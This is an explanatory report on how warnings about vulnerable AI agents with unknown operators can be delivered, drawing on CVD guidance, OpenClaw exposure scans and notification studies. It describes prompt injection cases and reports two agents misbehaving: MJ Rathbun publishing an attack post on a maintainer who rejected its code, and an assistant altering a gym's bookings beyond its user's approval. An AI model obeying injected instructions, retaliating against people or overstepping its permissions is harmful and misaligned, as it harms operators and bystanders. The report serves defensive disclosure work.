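# Who Is Notified When an AI Agent With an Unknown Operator Is Found Vulnerable

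## How does vulnerability disclosure work, and why does an agent with an unknown operator not fit?

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a weakness in a computer system so that someone can fix it before an attacker exploits it. The weakness, or vulnerability, may let an attacker read private data, alter records or knock a service offline. Researchers who find one often follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which they privately tell the people who can fix it, give them some time, and then publish their findings.

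An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or running code. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it credentials and instructions, and can switch it off. Some agents post comments or submit code publicly under account names that outsiders can't trace to anyone. If a stranger notices that such an agent is open to attack, coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) offers no obvious person to tell.

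### The ordinary procedure

The fullest account of CVD is CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a web handbook that revises a 2017 report of the same title by Householder, Wassermann and colleagues. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports between researchers and software companies since 1988. The guide reduces the process to two questions that everyone who knows about a vulnerability keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know? The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know.

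CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the parties involved. The finder discovers the flaw, and the reporter, often the same person, passes it on. The vendor made or maintains the product, the deployer must install the patch or apply another remedy, and a coordinator helps the others work together. One organisation can have several roles, as when a cloud company is both vendor and deployer. An agent's operator is a deployer, and is also a vendor if it wrote the software.

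When disclosure goes well, the finder starts by sending the vendor a written report. CERT/CC asks for the exact software or model version, how the finder came across the problem, a proof of concept (code or instructions that demonstrate it) and what an attacker could do. The vendor checks the report, acknowledges it and says when a patch should be ready, and the two agree to publish on the same day. Meanwhile, the finder may test the patch, and both sides draft advisories and swap them for comment. One of them also obtains a CVE identifier, which gives the vulnerability a standard name in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, if it qualifies under the CVE programme's rules. The patch and advisories come out on the agreed day, and the CVE record usually follows soon after.

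Running machines stay vulnerable until deployers hear about the patch, test it and install it. CERT/CC calls that work vulnerability management and places it downstream of CVD.

CERT/CC suggests that the finder bring in a coordinator if the vendor has not responded after about two weeks. When CERT/CC takes a case, it typically publishes within 45 days of first trying to reach the vendor.

The procedure can work for AI agents when someone identifiable is responsible for them. In November 2026, the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could extract a user's private conversations from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. NebuSec says Muse's team has fixed every weakness it described, The Hacker News reported in *Prompt Injection* (2026). Meta could do the whole repair itself because it wrote the software and runs the service. The research for *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic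 Coding Assistants* (2026) also followed standard procedure. The researchers reported each new vulnerability to the affected vendor at least 90 days before publication and checked the vendors' patches before giving details.

Knowing the vendor doesn't guarantee a fix. CERT/CC tried to coordinate with the vendor of MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, about a vulnerability that could let an attacker's text run commands on the machine. It received neither a patch nor a statement, and published *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) anyway. But the title named the product, so anyone running MS-Agent who read the note could tell that it concerned them.

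### A coding agent with nobody's name on it

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent has a pseudonymous account on a code-hosting site, and its profile lists no email address or company. The agent reads issue reports, the public notes in which users describe bugs, then writes fixes and submits them to other people's projects. A security researcher browsing one of those projects sees that the agent obeyed instructions hidden in an issue report and posted its own credentials in a public reply. Nothing on the page shows which model the agent runs on, which software drives it, where it runs, or who operates it.

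The weakness is prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its operator had given them. An agent's software places web pages, emails and files in the same working context as the operator's instructions, and the model may fail to tell them apart. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications for the third year running. Incidents have been limited, however, according to the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) also finds few documented attacks in live use, and cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers much preferred phishing and stolen passwords. Those studies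 are old for this field, so they are weak evidence of attackers' current habits.

### What the procedure takes for granted

CVD assumes that a finder can name a vendor and that the vendor is best placed to make the repair. This did not hold when CERT/CC issued a note about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can fool all such classifiers with specially altered inputs. The right audience was the developers who had used the method, since its inventors had not deployed anything, but CERT/CC could not know who those developers were or even which products contained such a model. The pseudonymous coding agent presents a narrower version of this problem. There is one system and presumably one operator, and the finder can watch the system work without being able to reach the operator.

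The report form also has a field for an exact version, which an agent doesn't really have. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a full description would routinely include the agent's functions and permissions, and possibly the state of its memory, its connections to other agents, its tools and their versions, the data it can reach and the messages it has exchanged. Hardly any of this is visible from outside. Agents also combine tools and data sources as they run, so the combination that caused the problem may never have existed during testing.

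A flaw in an agent may also be hard to reproduce. A vendor validates a report before acting on it, and may not pursue one it cannot reproduce. The cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model or changes in its context and surroundings. With ordinary software, a finder can install a copy and test it repeatedly. The researcher in the example has no copy of the agent, so trying again would mean attacking a stranger's live system.

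The last assumption is that a patch can exist. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that a complete patch for prompt injection may not. The paper uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges whether a flow of information is proper by the norms of the setting it happens in. For example, a project maintainer may properly ask a coding agent to post its error logs, but an attacker can make a request for secret keys look like the same thing. The paper argues that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the rules to stop this will block legitimate flows.

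If they are right, much of the protection has to come from limiting what the agent can reach, and for a self-run agent that is largely the operator's decision. Suppliers can still help. Muse's team fixed specific weaknesses, and CERT/CC counts workarounds and other mitigations as remedies alongside patches. But perhaps no one can honestly tell operators that installing an update will make them safe.

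Researchers have been extending CVD to cover some of this. *FLARE-AI* (2026) says existing disclosure arrangements lack precedent for many cases specific to machine learning, and points to Vultron, a formal model of disclosure among many vendors, coordinators and affected parties at once. Including more parties would help with an agent assembled from several suppliers' components, but it helps much less while the operator is unknown.

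### The layers of an agent

An agent is made of several parts, and who can fix a vulnerability depends on which part it is in. The model comes from a model provider, the company that trains or serves it. The agent software is the framework or application that connects the model to tools, memory and accounts. It runs on a host, which might be a rented cloud machine or a laptop. The tools may be small programs on the same machine or services on somebody else's server. The operator adds their own instructions and credentials.

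The table uses "flaw" in a wide sense, for any condition or behaviour that breaks a system's security or safety policy.

| Layer | Example of a flaw | Who can fix it | Whom an outsider can find | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Follows hidden instructions too readily | The model provider, in part | The provider, if the finder can tell which model it is | Operators of agents on that model, and people those agents deal with |
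| Agent software | Treats a stranger's email as an order from the operator | The software's maker, after which operators must update | The maker, if the finder can recognise the software | Everyone running the affected version, and people whose data their agents hold |
| Tools and tool servers | A tool passes hostile instructions back to the model | Whoever maintains the tool or runs the server | The maintainer of a public tool; often nobody for a private one | Every agent connected to the tool |
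| Host | The machine accepts connections from anyone on the internet | The operator for its own settings; the hosting company for its equipment | The hosting company, if the agent's network address is visible | The operator, and other systems the machine can reach |
| Operator's instructions and credentials | The agent holds a key far broader than its job needs | The operator, though whoever issued the key can cancel it | Nobody, if the operator is unknown; perhaps the key's issuer | The operator, and everyone whose systems the key opens |

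CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-57495* describes a flaw in AgenticMail, software that gives agents their own email addresses and phone numbers. Parts of the program acted on incoming mail without checking that the operator had sent it, so an outsider's email could reach an agent that held the operator's full permissions. The record lists the affected packages and the first safe version of each, so a finder who knows that an agent runs on AgenticMail can tell whom to notify, and operators who read it can see which version to install.

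The coding agent's flaw spans more than one row. The software passed hidden text to the model, the model followed it, a tool let the model post publicly, and the operator had left credentials where the model could reach them. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges gets a more trusted program to do what they could not do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent's architecture can obscure what caused a particular action. Each supplier reading the researcher's report could reasonably suspect one of the others, and the researcher cannot settle the question because they cannot identify any of the suppliers.

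### Flaws that no supplier can repair

The bottom row of the table is awkward because a flaw there may exist in only one installation. CERT/CC's *Products and Instances* compares a product to a make and model of car, and an instance to the particular car in your driveway. A design fault affects the product, but an instance can be vulnerable even when the product is sound, for example because someone set a permission wrongly.

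Agents offer many chances to do that. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only one user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In both cases, the software may be working as its maker designed it. OWASP reviewed AI security incidents from the first quarter of 2026 and traced many of the risks to misconfigurations, excessive permissions and design flaws rather than traditional software bugs, SC Media reported. The maker can ship safer settings with the next release, which may well spare future operators the same mistake. But unless it also runs the service, it cannot take back a permission that an operator has already granted on their own machine.

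CVD is mainly a process for fixing products. Finding and fixing vulnerable instances is part of vulnerability management, which deployers carry out on systems they know they own. According to CERT/CC, an outsider who finds a misconfigured instance can report it directly to the deployer, sometimes through a disclosure programme the deployer has set up for such reports. The finder can't use this route when an agent's operator is unknown, because they can't identify the deployer.

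### Why the operator is unknown

Operators go unnamed for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Some carelessly leave the agent's profile blank, never imagining that a stranger might need to contact them. These operators would probably welcome a warning, and a required contact field at sign-up might solve the whole problem.

Other operators choose to use a pseudonym. A developer might not want an employer to connect them with a side project, or might have been harassed. They may be willing to hear about a flaw as long as they don't have to give their name. A relay would suit them, because it would forward the warning without telling the finder who the operator is. CVD already offers a similar service in the other direction, to finders who want to stay anonymous. CERT/CC suggests that they go through a coordinator, perhaps with a pseudonym and a throwaway email account.

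Some operators hide on purpose, for example because their agent sends spam or breaks the rules of the site it works on. They will skip any voluntary register or fill it with false details, and they may not answer a message sent through a relay because answering is risky. Warning them may also be undesirable if it makes a spam operation more secure.

These cases can look identical to the researcher, who sees a made-up name and an empty profile. The researcher has to decide what to do without knowing which kind of operator runs the agent.

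### Vulnerable agents and harmful agents

A warning that an agent is vulnerable also differs from a complaint that it is doing harm. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the system. Traditional security reporting treats the operator as the victim, so it makes sense to tell the operator first.

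An AI agent can cause harm without being attacked. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The assistant was pursuing its user's request by means the user had not approved, and nobody had hijacked it. The gym and the customer who lost a place most needed to know.

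A vulnerable agent can become a compromised one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker who compromises an agent can use its legitimate access to steal data or disable defences while the agent appears to work normally. When the coding agent posts its credentials, it is vulnerable, and the operator is the main person in danger. If somebody copies those credentials and submits malicious code under the agent's name, the projects that trust the account are also in danger and need a warning, whether or not anyone finds the operator.

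## How common are agents whose operators cannot be identified?

Companies that scan the internet provide the closest thing to a census of self-run agents. In 2026, several of them searched for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people install on their own laptops or rented servers. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw by the end of that week.

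People can run OpenClaw without telling anyone. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes a basic set-up in which the operator installs the software and then connects it to a model provider. The operator can then link the agent to email, messaging apps and code repositories. The model provider may hold a billing record, but nothing in the set-up identifies the operator to a stranger.

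### How a scan finds an agent

OpenClaw comes with a control panel, a web page where the operator talks to the agent and changes its settings. By default, the panel accepts connections on port 18789. It is safer when only the operator's own machine can reach it. But many people want to use their agent from anywhere, and the easiest way is to open the panel to the internet, which creates an exposed instance.

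To find these instances, a scanner tries one or more ports on every public internet address. When something answers, it compares the reply with a fingerprint, a feature that OpenClaw has and other software probably lacks. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* used a web page titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" as the fingerprint. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* also used the favicon, the small picture that a browser shows beside a page's title. The firm computed a hash of the picture, a short code that identical files share, and searched for other machines serving a file with the same code.

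Censys counted 21,639 exposed OpenClaw instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, SecurityScorecard later found 40,214 instances on 28,663 IP addresses. It judged 12,812 of the instances, about 32 per cent, to be open to remote code execution, which means an attacker could run their own commands on the machine.

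Many of the other agents were visible but not open to everyone. Most of the panels Censys saw required a token, which works like a password. This may not have protected them much, since Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token.

The firms disagree about why so many panels were exposed. Censys says OpenClaw listens only to the local machine by default, while SecurityScorecard says it listens to the whole internet by default. Cruz says the set-up program prompts the operator to choose.

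### Why the counts differ

Later figures for 2026 range from about 54,000 to about 500,000. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported SecurityScorecard's next total. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, repeats the highest figure from other reports. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) is a blog post from a small publisher that ran its own query on Censys's data. Two news reports from October, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026), give Censys's own later counts.

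| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Exposed OpenClaw instances | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Panels with one of the two older names in the title |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, in Cruz | More than 30,000 | Every distinct instance seen on port 18789 on any day |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Matches for the favicon |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu | More than 135,000 | Internet-facing instances |
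| Late March | Other reports, in *ASTELD* | About 500,000 | Internet-facing instances |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Instances on four ports that had answered very recently |
| 7 April | Censys, in Pogorelec | 85,478 | Exposed control panels |
| By July | Censys, in Sabin | More than 54,000 | Exposed control panels |

Some of the spread between counts comes from real growth. Jeremy Turner, who heads threat intelligence at SecurityScorecard, said that the first scan for a vulnerability usually finds the most machines and later scans find fewer as people install patches. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that later scans for OpenClaw instead found more, because new users kept arriving.

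The choice of fingerprint affects the count at least as much. Censys's January query covered the two older names but not "OpenClaw Control", the title that panels had just begun to show. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances by title and, about a day later, 40,214 by favicon, of which only 23,505 showed an active control panel.

Instances and addresses are also different units, because one machine can run several copies of OpenClaw. The early figures average 1.4 instances per address. But in another part of the same research, SecurityScorecard started with more than 40,000 favicon matches and ended with 4,574 distinct addresses that it could tie to a network. The shares it gives for each network add up to more than 150 per cent, so some addresses must appear more than once. The firm doesn't reconcile the 4,574 addresses with the 28,663.

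Bitsight's total of 30,000 OpenClaw instances is also higher than the number online on any single day. Bitsight scanned the whole internet every day for nearly two weeks and counted any instance that turned up even once. During that time, people were trying the software out and switching it off again.

For these reasons the apparent fall in exposure during the spring is hard to interpret. CyberDesserts reported a 53 per cent drop in six weeks, but it was comparing SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with its own count of 63,070, which came from a different scanner, and Censys counted 85,478 panels only a week later. Censys's count then fell to about 54,000 by July. This is better evidence of a decline because one company made both counts, although it may have changed its method in between. CyberDesserts points out that when an operator closes the port, the agent drops out of the count but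 keeps running with the same permissions.

A scan can also count things that aren't anybody's assistant, such as honeypots, which are decoy machines that security researchers set up to record what attackers do to them. Cruz quotes one team that put a honeypot on OpenClaw's port and received the first probes within minutes. A convincing honeypot has the same fingerprint as a real assistant. SecurityScorecard says the machines it found were not honeypots or test copies, but does not describe how it ruled them out.

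Scans also miss agents whose operators reach their panel through a tunnel, a private connection that leaves no open port for a scanner to find. Censys knew of operators who used Cloudflare's service for this, but could not find a reliable figure for how many.

### From an address to an operator

A finder who has an agent's IP address can look up who registered it. The record usually names the company that holds the block of addresses, such as a cloud provider or a phone network, but not the customer using the address. Cloud companies also reassign addresses, so the customer may have changed since the scan.

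Cruz used Bitsight's map of which organisations own which internet addresses to see who was running OpenClaw. The largest group of instances fell under "technology", the sector that includes hosting companies. For those instances, the map identified only the hosting company, not the operator. Other instances belonged to organisations in health care, finance, insurance and government, so someone who found a vulnerable one would at least know which organisation to contact.

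Some operators had unintentionally identified themselves. SecurityScorecard found agents that carried a person's or company's name. It also traced 416 domains associated with exposed instances, and a domain may lead to a website with a contact page. There were far fewer domains than instances (40,214), though one domain can cover several instances.

Industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and generators, already posed the same difficulty before OpenClaw added a large number of new cases. Pogorelec reported that Censys counted about 134,000 machines exposing such systems in early 2026, and that roughly 70 per cent were on consumer or mobile networks, where the registration record points to the carrier. These machines are easy to find, but hardly anyone can tell who owns them.

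The number of addresses is also not a reliable count of people. One agent may serve a whole office, and one enthusiast may run ten agents on ten rented servers, so the 28,663 addresses could represent far fewer operators.

It would help to know how many operators heard about the problem, but SecurityScorecard, which says it works with vendors and cloud providers on disclosure, gives no number, and Censys reports no notifications. The Shadowserver Foundation has a more regular system. It scans the internet and sends free daily reports to the people who run networks. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for 15 programs that use AI agents to break into computers. Security teams use some of these programs legitimately on their own systems. The scans found about 4,200 exposed copies on 23 November 2026, up from just under 3,700 the day before, and Shadowserver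 includes the addresses in its daily reports. Because those reports go to networks, the number sent would not show how many operators were warned.

### The MJ Rathbun case

An address at least gives a finder somewhere to start, but the coding agent in the earlier example has only an account name. In February 2026, somebody tried very hard to find the operator of a real agent of that kind.

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw and used the account name crabby-rathbun on the code-hosting site GitHub. It submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking the maintainer. The maintainer believed the post was meant to damage their reputation and shame them into accepting the change. They described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece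 on Me* and asked the public to help work out what had happened.

A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The maintainer extended the data and found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. The regular activity was good evidence that no human had been typing, but it did not show who had started the agent or whether that person had told it to retaliate against people who got in its way.

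The maintainer also plotted the activity by time of day, which can sometimes show when a person sleeps and so roughly where they live. That failed because the agent spent much of its time replying to other people, so the plot seemed to show when American users were awake.

Another reader ran a reverse image search on the profile picture and found that it showed Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. The picture fits OpenClaw's lobster theme, and either the operator or the agent could have chosen it.

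The agent wrote in a public comment that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself. The maintainer thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight. That seems right, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its operator even when it has no information about them.

When tracing failed, the maintainer asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The operator could stay anonymous but had to prove that they controlled the agent by sending the maintainer a unique key in a private message and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

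The operator did come forward, without giving a name. None of the detective work had identified them.

The maintainer was a victim looking for the person responsible, and nobody in this case had found a vulnerability in OpenClaw. The case is therefore evidence of how hard it is to find operators, but it is little evidence of how they respond to security reports. Someone with a flaw to report would have faced the same search, and in some ways a harder one, because the maintainer could tell the whole story in public and the press covered it. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about it because a reporter had used AI that fabricated quotations, and the site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Most people running an OpenClaw agent that month probably heard about the case.

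A finder can't describe an unrepaired flaw to an audience of that size. They could ask the operator to get in touch without saying why, but even that may draw attackers to the agent. One commenter on the maintainer's post noticed that people had left many attempted prompt injections on MJ Rathbun's pages after the story came out.

The exchange of keys is the most reusable part of the episode. A finder who announces that they have something to tell an unknown operator may well hear from impostors, and sending the report to one of them would give them the attack. Exchanging keys deals with this risk without requiring the operator to give a name.

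### What commercial agents reveal about themselves

Even agents sold by companies may not identify themselves as AI. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, they found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

Websites can sometimes recognise an agent by technical means even if people cannot. Seven of the 30 products have published IP addresses and a stable, published user-agent string, which is the label software sends to identify itself to a website. Six others resemble a person using Chrome from an ordinary connection.

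Labels are also easy to copy. Attackers have been posing as the web crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek while looking for files that expose passwords on badly configured servers, according to GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials*. A website owner who trusted the label would complain to the wrong company.

A digital signature is harder to fake than a label, because producing a valid one requires a secret key. ChatGPT Agent, made by OpenAI, was the only product of the 30 that signed each request it sent to a website. OpenAI creates the signature with its secret key, and the website checks it against a matching key that OpenAI has published.

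The results for security contacts are somewhat better. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 had a vulnerability disclosure programme or a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Someone who discovers a flaw and knows which product is affected therefore has a better than even chance of finding an official way to report it to the developer.

The developer may not be the operator, though. Thirteen of the 30 products are business platforms on which customers set up their own agents, and these platforms generally leave customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. If a customer gives its agent too much access, an outsider may be unable to tell which customer operates the agent.

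Staufer and colleagues also limited their survey to products with large audiences or important developers. OpenClaw is not even among the 95 candidates they considered, and its first release with a control panel came out five days after their cut-off date. Self-run agents are unlikely to identify themselves more often than the surveyed products do.

### Measuring the missing share

None of these scans or surveys gives the share of deployed agents with no reachable operator. The scans count exposed panels, many of which belong to people a finder could trace. They also miss any agent that runs behind a closed port, as MJ Rathbun may have done. The number of unreachable operators could therefore be well above or well below the number of exposed instances.

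The total number of agents is also unknown, and OpenClaw accounts for only some of them. Pogorelec reported that in July 2026 Censys found 267,915 addresses running 44 kinds of AI-related software, 63 per cent more than nine months earlier. The most common was n8n, found at 113,926 addresses, an automation tool that many people use to connect agents to other services. Some of these machines run no agent.

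To measure this directly, researchers would have to sample agents as outsiders encounter them. They could take one sample of exposed panels and another of agent accounts on public sites, look for a contact for each, send a harmless message and count the replies. They would need to report the two samples separately, because tracing an operator from an IP address is very different from tracing one from an account name.

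Even then, silence would be hard to interpret. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies in their survey four weeks to check the entries for mistakes, and only 23 per cent had responded in any form by the time of publication, although all the companies had names and addresses. A request to check facts is less urgent than a warning about a security flaw, but the result suggests that many operators who don't answer a test message will have received it.

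## Can hosts, platforms and national security teams pass a warning on?

Even if the finder doesn't know who operates an agent, the operator is usually a customer of some company that could pass on a warning. It may be the hosting company that bills them for the server, the registrar that sold them the agent's domain name, or a site such as GitHub that has an email address for the agent's account. Researchers have run controlled experiments on such warnings, but with websites and servers, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI agents.

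*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) distinguishes two activities that people often confuse. Disclosure tells a vendor about a new flaw, while notification tells the people who run vulnerable machines about a known flaw. Warning everyone with an outdated copy of OpenClaw is notification. The case of the pseudonymous coding agent is an awkward mixture of the two, because the finder has to tell an operator about a flaw that is still secret. Every intermediary who handles the report learns how the attack works. A finder can reduce this risk by sending a short message first and keeping the details on a web page that opens only with a code, as several notification studies did.

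### The contact trail

WHOIS databases are public and show who registered an IP address. Besides the network's name, an entry usually gives an abuse contact, a mailbox for complaints about spam and attacks. The staff who read it are called the abuse desk.

These entries can be badly out of date. *‘I’m the mess that you wanted’* (Angelova, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2026) searched registration data for addresses belonging to Dutch municipalities and compared them with the addresses that 292 municipalities had reported to their own security team. Of the addresses the search attributed to municipalities, 63 per cent were not on the municipalities' lists, and the search missed 42 per cent of the addresses that were. The search deliberately included historical records, which probably raised the first figure. Neither figure is a finder's error rate, because the study started with organisations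 and looked for their addresses, whereas a finder starts with an address and looks for the organisation. But some entries had not changed since 2001, and a finder who trusts an entry that old could send details of a flaw to the wrong organisation.

An accurate entry for an IP address may still name a wholesaler rather than the hosting firm that uses it. *Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with staff at 24 hosting firms and web agencies. One firm rented all its equipment and owned no IP addresses, so abuse reports reached it only through its supplier. A warning about an agent on one of its servers would have to pass through the supplier and then the firm before it reached the operator.

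If the agent has a domain name, the finder can also look up its registration, although registrars now hide most owners' details. Another option is to write to the addresses that an internet standard recommends for every domain, such as security@ and abuse@, but these often don't exist. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues wrote to thousands of websites for *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), and 85 per cent of their first messages to security@ addresses bounced.

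A newer standard, RFC 9116, defines security.txt, a small text file kept at a fixed place on a website, which lists a contact for security reports and an expiry date. It would suit an operator who wants to keep a pseudonym, because the contact can be a throwaway mailbox and the file works on a bare IP address as well as on a domain. But the operator has to create the file, and someone who has left an agent's control panel open to the internet by mistake probably hasn't thought to do so. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos describe a project that warned operators of IoT backends, the servers behind internet-connected devices, and found that most offered neither a security.txt file nor anything equivalent.

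Contact files seem to work where people keep them up to date. The advertising industry has its own, called ads.txt and sellers.json. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) used the addresses in them to send about 1,900 warnings. Recipients opened 79.5 per cent, a higher rate than in earlier studies, and the paper suggests that the files were the reason. However, websites that sell advertising have a commercial reason to maintain these files, which agent operators lack.

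When an agent is known only by its account name, the platform is the only place left to ask. GitHub's terms allow automated accounts if a human sets them up, supplies a valid email address and accepts responsibility for them. GitHub should therefore have had an email address for whoever opened the crabby-rathbun account, although that person may not have checked it.

Many operators connect their agent to their inbox, so the agent may read an emailed warning before the operator does. If the message includes a working example of a prompt injection, a vulnerable agent might obey it. The agent might also reply to the finder in the operator's name, or publish the report. A careful finder would leave the example out of the first message, even though this would make the warning less convincing.

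### What an intermediary may reveal

A host typically knows its customer's name, email address and payment details, though the customer may have given false ones. A platform may know only a user's email address and login IP addresses. Neither necessarily knows that the account holder is running an agent.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally stops providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena or other legal process, but it does not stop them from giving the same records to a private person. Privacy laws elsewhere, such as the EU's data protection regulation, are stricter, and companies make their own promises to customers. A host also gains nothing by naming a customer to a stranger who reports a flaw. It can avoid most of these problems by forwarding the message to the customer, because the customer's name then never leaves the company.

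### Three companies host most of the exposed agents in one sample

In *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, published on 3 February 2026, the security firm Hunt.io looked up the networks behind 2,500 addresses with exposed OpenClaw instances. Hosting and cloud companies held 98.6 per cent of the addresses. DigitalOcean held 35.2 per cent, Alibaba's companies 26.4 per cent and Tencent 12.3 per cent.

If those three companies forwarded warnings, they could reach the operators of about 74 per cent of the addresses Hunt.io looked up, which would be far easier than finding thousands of people one at a time. Hunt.io looked up only a fraction of the roughly 17,500 instances it had found, so these shares may not hold for the rest.

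Hosts also can't help with agents on people's own laptops, which may be just as vulnerable. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenClaw's developers patched in late January. A malicious web page could make the operator's browser send the control panel's token to an attacker, who could then take over the agent. This worked even if the panel accepted connections only from the operator's machine. A scan would not find an agent set up that way, so no abuse desk would hear about it.

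### How hosts treat a warning

Abuse desks read reports. All but three of the people Stivala and colleagues interviewed knew about vulnerability notifications, and most dealt with them regularly. The interviewees cared more about evidence, such as logs or a proof of concept, than about who sent the message.

Nearly all the firms would remove the material or take the site offline if a customer's site was sending spam or hosting a phishing page. But if the customer's software only had a weakness that someone could exploit, most firms considered it the customer's responsibility. Their fees were too low to pay for repairs, and a firm that changed a customer's software could be liable if something broke. An analyst at one large host said the company received a "bajillion" tickets a day.

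This attitude is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the finder only needs the host to forward the warning. Several firms that sell unmanaged servers, which customers maintain themselves, thought their legal duty ended with telling the customer. But one firm left customers' websites alone even when attackers had obviously broken into them. The interviews are staff's own accounts of what they did, and the firms were anonymous, so they may not represent DigitalOcean, Alibaba or Tencent.

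Abuse reports get a faster response, so finders may be tempted to describe a vulnerable agent as abusive, which could lead the host to shut it down. In a 2016 experiment, some hosts threatened to take down customers' websites unless the customers quickly fixed flaws that researchers had reported. A shutdown makes sense if an attacker already controls the agent, but if the agent is only vulnerable, a shutdown may cut off something the operator depends on and discourage the finder from reporting the next vulnerable agent.

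An intermediary that wants customers to fix a problem can be very effective. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos review a 2019 study in which a medium-sized internet provider warned 688 of its customers about insecure devices. Of the customers who received only an email, 75.1 per cent fixed the problem. Of those placed in a "walled garden", which restricts internet access until the customer deals with the warning, 86.6 per cent did. The researchers had selected the customers, and the provider knew exactly who they were, so these rates are probably near the upper end of what a host could achieve.

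### What happened when researchers warned thousands of owners

Outsiders have had much less success. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) warned thousands of network operators about industrial control systems open to the internet, missing firewall rules for IPv6 (the newer type of internet address), and servers that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. They sent some warnings to operators' abuse contacts and others through national response teams or US-CERT, the US government's team, and compared the results with networks they had not yet warned.

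Detailed messages sent straight to abuse contacts worked best. After two weeks, contacts who received them were 2.4 times as likely as unwarned ones to have fixed at least one machine with the IPv6 problem, and three times as likely to have secured a control system. Even so, no method got more than 18 per cent of contacts to fix anything. Warnings about the traffic amplifiers made no measurable difference, and neither did a second round of messages. Networks that were supposed to be warned through US-CERT did no better than unwarned networks.

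*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) divided 44,790 vulnerable websites into five equal groups. The researchers warned four of the groups, each through a different channel: standard email addresses, the domain's registered contact, the host's abuse desk, or response teams and similar trusted bodies. The fifth, a control group, received no warning until the experiment ended about a month later. Each message linked to a technical report, so the researchers could see whether anyone had opened it. People opened only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports, or 5.8 per cent.

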